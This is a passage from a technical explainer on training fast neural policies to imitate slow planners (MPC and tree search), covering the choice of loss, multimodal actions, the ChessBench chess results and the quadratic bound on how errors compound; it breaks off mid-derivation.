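# Training a fast policy to imitate a slow planner, and the distribution-shift problem

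## Slow planners and the fast policies that replace them

Many machines that act in steps, from robots to game-playing programs, choose each action with a planner, a procedure that predicts the consequences of many possible actions and picks the best it finds. Planners often choose well, but they have to calculate afresh at every step, which may take too long. One remedy is to run the planner ahead of time, record what it does in many situations, and train a neural network, called a policy, to give the same actions directly in a fraction of the time. Control engineers call this approximate model predictive control when the planner is an optimiser. Machine-learning researchers treat it as a branch of imitation learning, the study of learning from a teacher's behaviour. The main difficulty is that the policy rarely copies the planner exactly, and its small mistakes carry the machine into situations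 that the recordings do not cover.

### States, actions and policies

The state is the list of numbers that describes a system well enough to predict what it will do next. For a car keeping to its lane, the list might hold the distance from the lane's centre, the heading and the speed. The action is whatever the controller sets, here the steering angle. In a tutorial on the field, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the general setting with two functions, which in machine-learning notation read

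$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t).$$

The function $f$ gives the next state from the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and a disturbance $w_t$, such as a gust of wind. The policy $\pi$ gives the action from the state. (Control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, and call the policy a feedback controller.) If the sensors do not capture the whole state, the policy acts on an observation, such as a camera image. A rollout is one run of a policy in the system or a simulator, in which the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches. The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in a rollout.

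An open-loop controller fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries them out whatever happens, while a closed-loop controller measures the state before each action. Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* that open-loop control is brittle when there is noise. For example, if a gust moves a car off its planned path, every later command in the sequence was chosen for a position the car is no longer in.

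### One step of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans in open loop and acts in closed loop. At each step the controller measures the state $s$ and uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. In the standard linear version it chooses $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(s_k^\top Q s_k + a_k^\top R a_k\right) + s_N^\top P s_N,$$

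starting from $s_0 = s$, with $s_{k+1} = A s_k + B a_k$ as the model and with limits on the states and actions. The matrix $Q$ penalises distance from the target, $R$ penalises effort, and $P$ stands in for the costs that fall after the last planned step. The number $N$ is the planning horizon. The controller applies only $a_0$, throws the rest of the sequence away, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

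*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) gives a small example. Springs join two one-kilogram masses to each other and to the walls on either side. A controller brings both masses to rest by pushing on one of them with a force of at most half a newton. The state consists of four numbers, the position and speed of each mass. Every half second, the controller measures the state, computes the best sequence of seven forces, and applies the first.

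Optimisation takes nearly all of the planner's time. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. With a nonlinear model, the solver usually has to improve a guess over many iterations and may settle on a solution that is only locally best. The number of iterations also changes from state to state, so the solve time varies. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, count this variation as one of two properties that limit MPC in space flight, because a solve can overrun the interval between actions. The interval must therefore allow for the slowest solve, which can take much longer than the average. On a motor-driven pendulum, the planner of De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural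 Imitation*, needed 114 milliseconds per action on average and 733 at worst, while the network that replaced it needed less than one.

### One decision by Monte Carlo tree search

When the actions are separate choices, such as moves in a board game, the planner is more often a tree search. The root of the tree is the current state, each branch is an action, and each further node is the state that action leads to. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree one iteration at a time. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), a survey, divides each iteration into four phases. Selection follows a path from the root through the part of the tree already in memory. Expansion adds a new node at the end of that path. Simulation plays the game from there to its end with random moves. Most authors call this run a playout, but some call it a rollout, in a different sense from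 the one above. Backpropagation, which here is unrelated to training a neural network, adds the result to the statistics of every node on the path.

The usual rule for selection, UCT, picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ counts the trials of the action. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. One move has an average of 0.6 over 60 trials and another has 0.5 over 10. With $C=\sqrt{2}$, a common starting value, the scores come to about 0.99 and 1.46, so the next iteration tries the second move, although its average is lower. When the budget of time or iterations runs out, the program plays a move from the root. Świechowski and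 colleagues give the rule of taking the highest average; *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) takes the move with the most visits.

The search is slow because it repeats the same steps many times. Molom-Ochir, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search*, profiled the four phases and found that playouts take the largest share of the time on an ordinary processor. On a graphics card running the traditional algorithm, the largest share was updating the statistics, at 68.2%. Adding hardware gives a limited speedup because each selection reads statistics that the previous iteration has just changed. Even their special-purpose chip design runs only about 2,400 iterations per second on a 9×9 Go board, so a search of 5,000 iterations takes about two seconds per move. The search can stop at any moment and return the best move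 so far, but that move is then based on fewer iterations. A video-game competition that Świechowski and colleagues describe allows 40 milliseconds per move, enough for fewer than a hundred iterations at that rate.

### Storing the answers in a table

Explicit MPC is an older way to reduce the computation MPC needs at run time. It keeps the planner exact but does all the optimising in advance. At the best solution to the linear problem above, some of the limits bind (for example, a force is at its maximum) and the others do not. As long as the same limits bind, the best first action is a fixed matrix times the state plus a fixed offset, $a = K_i s + g_i$. The states that share a set of binding limits form a region with flat sides. Explicit MPC computes every region offline and stores its boundaries along with its $K_i$ and $g_i$. In use, the controller finds the region that contains the measured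 state and does one small matrix multiplication and an addition.

The problem is the number of regions. In the example of the two masses, each of the seven planned forces can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations before the limits on position and speed are counted. Not every combination occurs, but Karg and Lucia's table still has 2,317 regions and takes up 691.9 kilobytes, for a system with four state variables and one force. A second force with its own limits would raise the number of combinations to $3^{14}$, about 4.8 million. Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025) state in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* that the work of listing the regions grows exponentially with the dimension of the system and the planning horizon. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*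 (2021) also reports exponential growth, with the state dimension and the number of constraints. In the simulations of *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026), which coupled between two and five subsystems of two states each, the number of regions grew exponentially with the number of subsystems, at a planning horizon of only three steps.

Finding the right region also takes time. A search tree over the boundaries speeds up the lookup, but Karg and Lucia could not compute such trees for their examples once the planning horizon reached three.

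The exponential rate is a worst case, and a careful design can stay well below it. Silva and Silvestre built a table for a spacecraft approaching a target, with six state variables and a planning horizon of 51 steps, that fits in 10.5 megabytes and returns an action in under 300 nanoseconds. They achieved this partly by letting the optimiser freely choose only a short run of actions within that horizon. Memory therefore does not rule out explicit MPC for every system of moderate size. But their model is linear, and the division into flat-sided regions depends on that. A planner with a strongly nonlinear model, or a tree search over board positions, has no such table.

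### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning gives up exactness and fits a function to examples of the planner's choices. The engineer lets the planner control the system from many starting states, records each state and the action the planner took there, and trains a network on the pairs as in any supervised learning problem. In the formulation of Ahn and colleagues, training looks for

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert \pi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big) - \pi^\star\big(s_t^{(i)}\big) \right\rVert,$$

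where $\pi^\star$ is the planner, $s_t^{(i)}$ is the state that the planner reached at step $t$ of its $i$-th run, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the network can represent. Every state in the sum comes from a run with the planner in control.

Imitation learning is older than its use on planners. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace one of its first successes to ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

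For the two masses, Karg and Lucia trained a network with six hidden layers of six units on 25,952 samples. Its 247 numbers take up 1.93 kilobytes, about 360 times less than the table. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it took 1.5% longer on average to bring the masses to rest. Such a small network can do this well because each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum, and a network of such units also divides the states into flat-sided regions with an affine rule in each. The number of regions it can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the storage grows only linearly. One evaluation took 1.6 milliseconds on a cheap microcontroller. Every evaluation uses the same few multiplications and additions whatever the state, and Schoellig and colleagues give this constant running time, along with the speed, as a main reason for using the method.

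Tree search can also serve as the teacher. In Atari video games, tree-search planners scored far higher than DQN, the leading learned player at the time, but ran orders of magnitude too slowly for live play. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) used these planners to produce training data for a network that was fast enough for live play, and the network beat DQN.

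### How a planner differs from a human teacher

Most work on imitation learning has assumed human teachers, and Osa and colleagues describe the usual expert as a human operator. A planner is more convenient in several ways. The most useful is that one can query it at any state, including states it would never have reached by itself. Ahn and colleagues note that this only requires solving the optimisation problem from that state. A human driver can show how they drive, but has trouble saying exactly how far they would turn the wheel in a skid they have never been in. However, MPC has a solution only where some sequence of actions satisfies all the constraints. When a policy under training strays outside the permitted states, Ahn and colleagues query the planner at the nearest permitted state instead.

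Unlike a human teacher, a planner also does not tire, so its answers do not get worse over thousands of queries. It comes with a model and an explicit objective. Engineers can use the model to run the half-trained policy in simulation, where a crash does no damage. They can use the objective to score a whole rollout by what it achieved, not only by how closely its actions match the planner's. A human teacher's objective is usually unstated, and inverse reinforcement learning is a separate family of methods for inferring it from demonstrations.

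However, each answer takes computing time, so the slowness that makes the planner unfit for use also limits how much training data it can produce. De Baecke and colleagues report that this strongly limited the training set they could generate. At two seconds per search, labelling a million Go positions would occupy one of the chips described above for more than three weeks. Running many searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. How a method uses its planner queries therefore matters as much as how many errors it removes. A planner may also use information that the policy will lack in use. The Atari planners, for example, exploit information unavailable to human players, according to the abstract of *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*.

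### Distribution shift

A policy's output helps determine its next input, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where a network that mislabels one photograph still receives the next one from the same collection. Ahn and colleagues trace the effect step by step. At the first decision, the policy faces the same starting states as the planner did and performs about as well as its training suggests. The second state depends on the policy's first action, so it comes from a slightly different distribution, and each further step can lead to states that the recordings cover less well. Distribution shift is this difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it acts.

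The damage from distribution shift varies widely. The network for the two masses lost almost no performance. In the simulations of Ahn and colleagues, training on states the policy had reached outperformed behaviour cloning on unstable systems, where a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. How fast the total error rises with the horizon depends on assumptions about the system and the teacher.

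Suppose a planner drives a car along a straight road and never lets it stray more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane. A policy trained on thousands of records of this driving will match the planner closely on new records of the same kind, so a test on held-out data won't reveal how the policy fails when it drives the car itself. If it steers a fraction of a degree too far to the right, the car is 30 centimetres off centre after a few seconds. The policy has no training examples from that position, so the steering angle it outputs may well be too small or point the wrong way. The car drifts to 50 centimetres, then to 80, and the training data become less useful for choosing the angle as it moves further from the recorded positions. The planner would have steered back from any of these positions, but it never came near the verge, so the records contain no examples of how to recover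 from there.

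## What the policy is trained to copy

A planner produces the action it carries out, along with a whole plan and its predicted cost or, if it is a tree search, statistics on every move it has tried. Whoever trains the policy must choose which of these to record as the target, which the network learns to output, and the loss, the formula that scores the network's output during training. These choices affect how large the policy's errors are on the recorded states and how much damage each error does, but they do not remove distribution shift.

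### The first action

Behaviour cloning copies only the planner's first action. Most work on approximate MPC scores the network by its squared error, $\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a^\star(s)\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $a^\star(s)$ is the planner's first action in state $s$. When the actions are separate choices, such as chess moves, the network outputs a probability for each one, and the usual loss is log loss, or cross-entropy, $-\log \pi_\theta(a^\star(s)\mid s)$. This loss is about 0.05 if the network gives the planner's move a probability of 95%, and about 3.0 if it gives 5%.

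These losses measure how far the policy's output is from the planner's, but not the consequences of the difference. Suppose a car is ten centimetres from the right-hand verge and the planner steers two degrees to the left. Policies that steer one degree left and three degrees left have the same squared error, but the first may put a wheel on the grass, while the second only brings the car back to the centre of the lane a little early.

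### The whole plan

The rest of the planned sequence is available at no extra cost, since the optimiser has to compute it anyway. Hoffmann, Fernandez Clausen and colleagues (2024), in *PlanNetX*, trained a network to reproduce all 30 steps of a plan for controlling a car's speed behind other traffic. They compared two losses, one on the planned actions and one on the planned states:

$$L^{a} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\lVert \hat a_k - a_k^\star\rVert^2\right],\qquad L^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\gamma^k\lVert \hat s_k - s_k^\star\rVert^2\right].$$

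The hats mark the network's predictions, and $\gamma = 0.98$ gives the early steps slightly more weight. The network chooses an action, the planner's model computes the next predicted state, and the process repeats from that state until the end of the plan. An early mistake therefore changes all the later states, and the network can reduce $L^s$ by correcting for it with later actions. Such corrections don't reduce $L^a$, because each action has its own fixed target.

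In 1,540 simulated traffic scenarios, a car driven by a network trained on planned states deviated from the planner's own drive by an average of 0.24 metres. The average was 0.65 metres for a network trained only on the first action and 2.00 metres for one trained on planned actions. On held-out states, however, the network trained on planned states had by far the worst first actions, with a squared error of 107.68, against 0.66 for the network trained on first actions. The controlled quantity was snap, the third derivative of velocity, which the planner often switched abruptly between extremes. Quite different sequences of snap can produce nearly the same motion, so a low error on held-out actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for good driving.

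The policy saves more time when the car needs only one action than when it needs a full plan. It produced one action in 0.10 milliseconds and a full plan in 2.62, while the planner took 6.44. The model of the car was linear, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that training through a nonlinear model could be unstable.

### Weighting an error by what it costs

A planner's objective can replace the distance to its action altogether. Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, fix the first action of the plan to whatever the policy outputs and let the optimiser choose the rest:

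$$Q(s,a) = \min_{a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(s_k,a_k) + E(s_N)\quad\text{with } s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $E$ is the cost of the final state, and both include penalties for breaking the limits. The loss is the average of $Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))$ over the training states. For the car near the verge, steering one degree now has a higher $Q$ than steering three, because even the best continuation after steering one degree passes closer to the grass.

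Training also needs the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, which the solver produces as a by-product (the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint $a_0=a$). The computational burden comes from the number of solves. The policy's output changes with every update, so each training example needs a new optimisation every time it is used. The same paper proposes a version that needs less computation. It solves the planner's problem for a state, approximates the costs and dynamics around that solution, and scores the policy's action with the resulting quadratic programme. This approximation is convex, so its slope never points away from the planner's action, whereas the slope of the exact $Q$ sometimes does.

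Ghezzi and colleagues tested the losses on a cart that must keep a rod upright. All the policies learned from rollouts that mixed the planner's actions with their own, so only the loss differed. The policy trained with squared error broke a limit in 22.5% of rollouts, compared with 9.0% for the exact Q-loss and 8.8% for its approximation. Average costs were similar, at 2.27, 2.31 and 2.18 respectively, compared with 1.89 for the planner. The Q-loss and its approximation therefore helped mainly by keeping the policy within the limits. Training processed 152 batches of 32 examples per second with squared error, 15 with the approximation and 4 with the exact loss. If the planner is already slow, training that runs ten or forty times slower may rule the method out.

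### When the planner gives two answers

Squared error has a worse problem when the planner has more than one good action. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and steering to $-1$ or to $+1$ avoids it equally well. An optimiser that starts from a random guess will find each solution about half the time. If the policy outputs $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2 = a^2+1,$$

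which is smallest at $a=0$. The policy learns to drive straight into the obstacle, although no example in the data does so. More data only makes it more certain of the zero. If the planner goes right in 70% of cases, the policy learns $0.7-0.3=0.4$, which may still not be enough to get past. Absolute error is no better, since $\tfrac12|a-1|+\tfrac12|a+1|$ equals 1 for every $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the loss cannot tell a crash from a clean pass.

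A policy trained with squared error generally learns the average of the planner's actions in a state, which may not be an action the planner would ever take. This averaging can ruin the policy. In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) copied a planner for a robot arm with seven joints, which can reach most positions in many different ways. In simulation, the planner reached 93.18% of its targets, while a network trained with squared error reached 10.26%.

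### Mixtures and diffusion

One remedy is to let the network output several candidate actions with a weight for each. A mixture density network outputs $K$ bell curves and minimises

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\mathcal N\!\left(a^\star;\ \mu_k(s),\sigma_k^2(s)\right).$$

With $K=2$, the network can centre one curve on $-1$ and the other on $+1$, and the policy then follows one of them. Such networks run fast, but somebody has to set $K$ beforehand, and Marquez Julbe and colleagues note that the right number is hard to know in practice.

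They used a diffusion model instead, which needs no such number. During training, the method adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded plan $a^\star$ and asks a network $g_\theta$ to recover the original:

$$\tilde a_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a^\star + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\lVert a^\star - g_\theta(\tilde a_i, i, s)\rVert^2.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_i$ shrinks as the noise level $i$ rises. In use, the controller starts from pure noise and removes it in five steps. The loss is again a squared error, so at the first step the network outputs something close to the average of all the plans. But the remaining noise pushes the sample slightly to one side, and the next estimate averages mainly over the plans on that side. After a few steps, the sample has settled on a single plan.

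| Controller of the arm | Targets reached, simulation | Targets reached, real arm | Final position error, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 93.18% | 87.80% | 0.54 mm |
| Squared-error policy | 10.26% | 12.90% | 13.84 mm |
| Diffusion policy | 95.76% | 93.00% | 5.63 mm |

The diffusion policy was trained on 55.5 million plans. It reached more targets than the planner it copied because the researchers had removed the 5% of recorded plans in which the planner failed to reach its target. On the real arm, the policy acted 250 times a second and the planner 10 times. However, the policy's final error was about ten times the planner's. The policy took 0.85 milliseconds to produce a plan on a graphics card, while the planner took 47.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The policy needed 9.8 milliseconds on that same processor, so much of the speed-up came from the hardware.

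Sampling can also make the arm shake, because a policy that draws a new plan at every step may go left, then right, then left again. Marquez Julbe and colleagues pulled each new sample towards the previous plan and stopped adding noise in the last denoising steps. Their measure of switches between solutions fell from 3.00 to 0.01, and the median jerk fell by a factor of about twenty. They could not run the versions without this guidance on the real arm. A sampler can also draw a hundred plans at once and discard those that collide. With an obstacle in the workspace, this raised the share of simulated runs that stayed clear, within a 1% tolerance, from 88.5% to 95.1%, while the planner itself stayed clear in every run.

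### A loss that accepts either answer

The policy does not have to represent both solutions if the loss is content with either. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, start from the fact that the lowest achievable cost from a state is a single number, even when several actions achieve it. They first train a network $\hat V(s)$ to predict this cost, for which squared error is safe. They then train the policy to minimise

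$$L(s,a) = \ell(s,a) + \hat V\big(f(s,a)\big),$$

the cost of the next step plus the predicted cost from the state it leads to. This is close in spirit to the Q-loss, but it replaces the optimisation inside the training loop with one evaluation of a network.

The paper's smallest example has a next state of $s^2-a^2$ and a loss equal to the sum of the squares of the current and next states. Both $a=s$ and $a=-s$ bring the system to zero. At $s=0.8$, either action gives a loss of 0.64, while their average, $a=0$, gives $0.64+0.8^4\approx1.05$. A network trained with squared error on the planner's actions learned to output roughly zero everywhere, even with 10,000 samples. With the new loss, the same network learned one of the two solutions.

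They also steered a simulated robot around a disc at constant speed. Over 500 runs of 100 steps each, the policy trained with squared error spent 861 steps inside the disc, and the one trained with the new loss spent 108. Some contacts may have been unavoidable because runs could start very close to the edge. A controller that minimised the new loss at every step, with no policy network, spent 185 steps inside, though less deeply, and took about 650 times as long to compute each action.

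"Statistically consistent" means that the policy comes arbitrarily close to one of the optimal actions as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that some optimal policy is continuous, so that nearby states get nearby actions. This assumption can fail when there are obstacles. If the best action is to steer left from every position left of the centre line and right from every position right of it, a continuous policy that switches from left to right must steer straight ahead somewhere in between, towards the obstacle. An ordinary network is continuous, so it can narrow the strip of states where this happens but not remove it, unless it learns to pass on the same side every time. A diffusion policy avoids the problem because it picks a side at random.

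### When the planner sees more than the policy

Labels can also conflict because the planner uses information that the policy's input leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues produced this effect by making the forecast for the car in front jump at a random moment. One version of their network received only the forecast for the current step, which did not show when the jump would come, so it planned for an average case. Another version received the entire forecast and reproduced the planner's trajectory.

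Averaging also causes errors when the planner knows something the policy cannot see, and the remedies above do not fix them. Suppose a planner in a simulator knows whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. In one case out of ten there is a pedestrian and the planner brakes at 6 m/s²; otherwise it drives on. The policy sees the same camera image in all ten cases, so squared error teaches it to brake at 0.6 m/s² every time. A mixture or diffusion policy would brake hard in a random tenth of cases, regardless of where the pedestrian is present. Either label was safe to follow at the obstacle, but here only one is right in each case, and the policy cannot tell which.

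Costs are somewhat better targets than actions in this situation, since an average over the ten cases still includes the full cost of the collision. But each cost assumes that a fully informed planner takes over at the next step, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of slowing down to get a better view. The planner never demonstrates that manoeuvre either, because it already has the information. The direct solution is to give the policy the missing information, for example through a history of observations, or to restrict the planner to the information the policy will have.

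### Values and probabilities for every move

In a game with a limited number of legal moves, the planner can score all of them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on the estimated chance of winning after each legal move in a chess position. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and had the network predict the bin, with the loss

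$$-\sum_{z} q(z)\,\log P_\theta(z\mid s,a),$$

where $q$ is a narrow bump centred on the bin with the teacher's value. The policy evaluates the network for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. A variant predicts only the value of a position. To choose a move, it evaluates each position the player could reach and picks the worst one for the opponent.

A different target is the share of a tree search's visits that went to each move. The network learns to match these shares by minimising $-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $p$ is the visit share. If 800 visits divide into 480, 280 and 40, the targets are 60%, 35% and 5%, so the network learns that the second move is a serious alternative and the third is not. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero both train on this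 target.

Visit counts record how often the search explored each move, and the most-visited move is not always the best one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports puzzles in which Leela's network evaluated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

 

### The ChessBench study

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how closely a network can imitate a planner, on a scale that was unusually large in 2024. They collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. The teacher, Stockfish 16, was then the strongest chess engine, and it evaluated every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The largest network was a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with 270 million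 parameters.

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to outscore them by about ten to one. The tournament ratings below are based on 400 games between each pair of listed players.

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Lichess Elo against humans | Puzzles solved | Time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | no | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% | 14.5 |
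| Transformer, 136M | no | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% | 32.0 |
| Transformer, 270M | no | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | – | 1755 | – | 66.5% | – |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | – | – | 56.1% | 4.5 |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | – | – | 82.0% | 127.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | – | – | 95.6% | 293.1 |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 2224 | – | 88.6% | 4.3 |
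| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 2318 | – | 95.9% | 116.8 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 2620 | – | 99.6% | 116.1 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (teacher) | yes | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% | 1,525.3 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 2940 | – | 100.0% | 1,501.1 |

The largest policy chose its moves about 27 times faster than its teacher but was rated 412 points lower, so the teacher would be expected to score about 91% against it. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 points lower in play. Chess masters who studied its games found that most of its losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical blunder in the game. The policy has dozens of chances to make such a mistake in a game, far more than in a puzzle, which tests only a few moves.

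Search still helped, adding 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. Leela with 400 simulations was also far stronger than the largest transformer and took only twice as long per move, so copying Stockfish was not the best use of that much computing time. The researchers say they wanted to know whether a network could approximate the search, not to build a competitive engine.

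To compare targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained 9-million-parameter networks on a million chess games. The network trained on action values solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for position values and 65.7% for the teacher's best move alone. In matches between the three, the action-value network was 492 Elo points stronger than the best-move network, and the position-value network was 257 points stronger. But the action-value network had trained on far more examples, because each position has about 29 legal moves and each move has its own value. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the lead over the best-move network was 252 points for action values and 264 for position values. Most of the advantage of action values over position values therefore came from the extra examples. The best-move network was weakest in both comparisons, probably because its target leaves out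 the engine's evaluations of the other moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

The comparison changes when planner queries are the scarce resource, because labelling a position's value took one call to Stockfish, while labelling its best move, as done here, took one call for every legal move. Training on position values took the least engine time to produce a strong policy, provided the program can generate the positions that follow each move. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per label made little difference, with the small network solving 83.3% of puzzles instead of 84.0%.

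The policy played with two weaknesses because of what its data left out. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and Stockfish receives the earlier moves, but the policy sees only the current board. It could therefore repeat a position and turn a win into a draw. The researchers added a rule that values any move completing a third repetition at 50%, though the policy still cannot plan to avoid being forced into one. The policy also sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any, because every forced mate had a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice, so it still used search in those positions.

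The rating of 2895 against humans, which the paper calls grandmaster level, also calls for caution, because the same policy rated 2299 against bots. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games that a bot would play on, that the two groups' ratings are not comparable, and that bots punish blunders more reliably. The policy also plays worse from unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, the smallest policy rated 1539 on Lichess, compared with 2054 in the ordinary game.

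### Searchless chess since 2024

Later networks have needed much less computation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how the transformer represents the relations between squares, and trained a network of similar size on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. When the new network played its top-ranked move from a single evaluation, its rating was 2347, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the 270-million-parameter ChessBench policy, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the design raised the rating of Leela with search by over 100 points.

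Exact rankings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three ChessBench policies against only Stockfish and got 2,403, 2,505 and 2,584, with the middle-sized network ahead of the largest. Search still adds a lot of strength, at least to a network trained on a small budget. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated 1,658 by itself and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

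Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that imitating a search is the wrong goal for a policy that will play without one, because the search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that wins most often when no search follows. They started from a released Leela network and trained it further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding wins and draws. After about two thousand updates, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and played at least as well as before. A version trained further on puzzles alone improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play, so puzzle scores are an unreliable measure of how well a chess policy plays.

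Their other objection is distribution shift, since a program with search produced the original training games. No choice of target or loss corrects for this, because every loss in this section is an average over the states in the data.

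## How errors compound over a sequence of decisions

Suppose a policy chooses the planner's action in 99% of the states that the planner visits. If it stays among those states, it makes about one mistake in a rollout of 100 decisions, so the total damage depends mostly on what happens after that mistake. In the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the horizon, which is the number of decisions in the rollout. Under other assumptions it grows only linearly, and much of the theory since 2010 concerns which assumptions are enough to guarantee linear growth.

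### The quadratic bound

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a rollout, where each step costs between 0 and 1. An action counts as a mistake if it differs from the planner's, and the training error $\varepsilon$ is the share of mistakes on the states the planner visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a policy $\hat\pi$ copied from a planner $\pi^\star$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

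To see why, imagine that the policy and the planner start from the same state and meet the same disturbances. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it is in exactly the states the planner reaches. Let $e_t$ be the mistake rate at step $t$ on the planner's states. These rates average $\varepsilon$, so they sum to $T\varepsilon$, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that mistake the training error no longer limits what the policy does, and at worst every step from $t$ to the end costs 1. Therefore

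$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=T^2\varepsilon .$$

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. It reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$ only if all the mistakes happen at the first step. For example, a delivery robot chooses between two corridors when it sets off. The wrong corridor adds a cost of 1 per step, and the robot can't leave it. The policy enters the wrong corridor in 10% of rollouts and otherwise copies the planner perfectly. Over 100 steps, its training error averages 0.1%, but it adds 10 to the expected cost, which is exactly $100^2\times0.001$. The bound is therefore tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

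The bound is also useful only when the training error is very small. With a training error of 1% and a horizon of 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100, which no rollout can exceed anyway. Guaranteeing an extra cost below 1 requires a training error below 0.01%.

### A mistake that persists

The robot in the wrong corridor can never recover, but errors can grow quadratically even when mistakes are reversible, as Kääriäinen showed in 2006 with an example from sequence prediction. In one version, a policy has to keep a switch in its starting position. Its only input is the position it set at the previous step. It copies that position, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it sets the opposite one. After one such slip, it keeps copying the wrong position until a second slip cancels the first.

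Let $p_t$ be the chance that the switch is wrong at step $t$. It is wrong either because it was wrong before and the policy copied it, or because it was right and the policy slipped:

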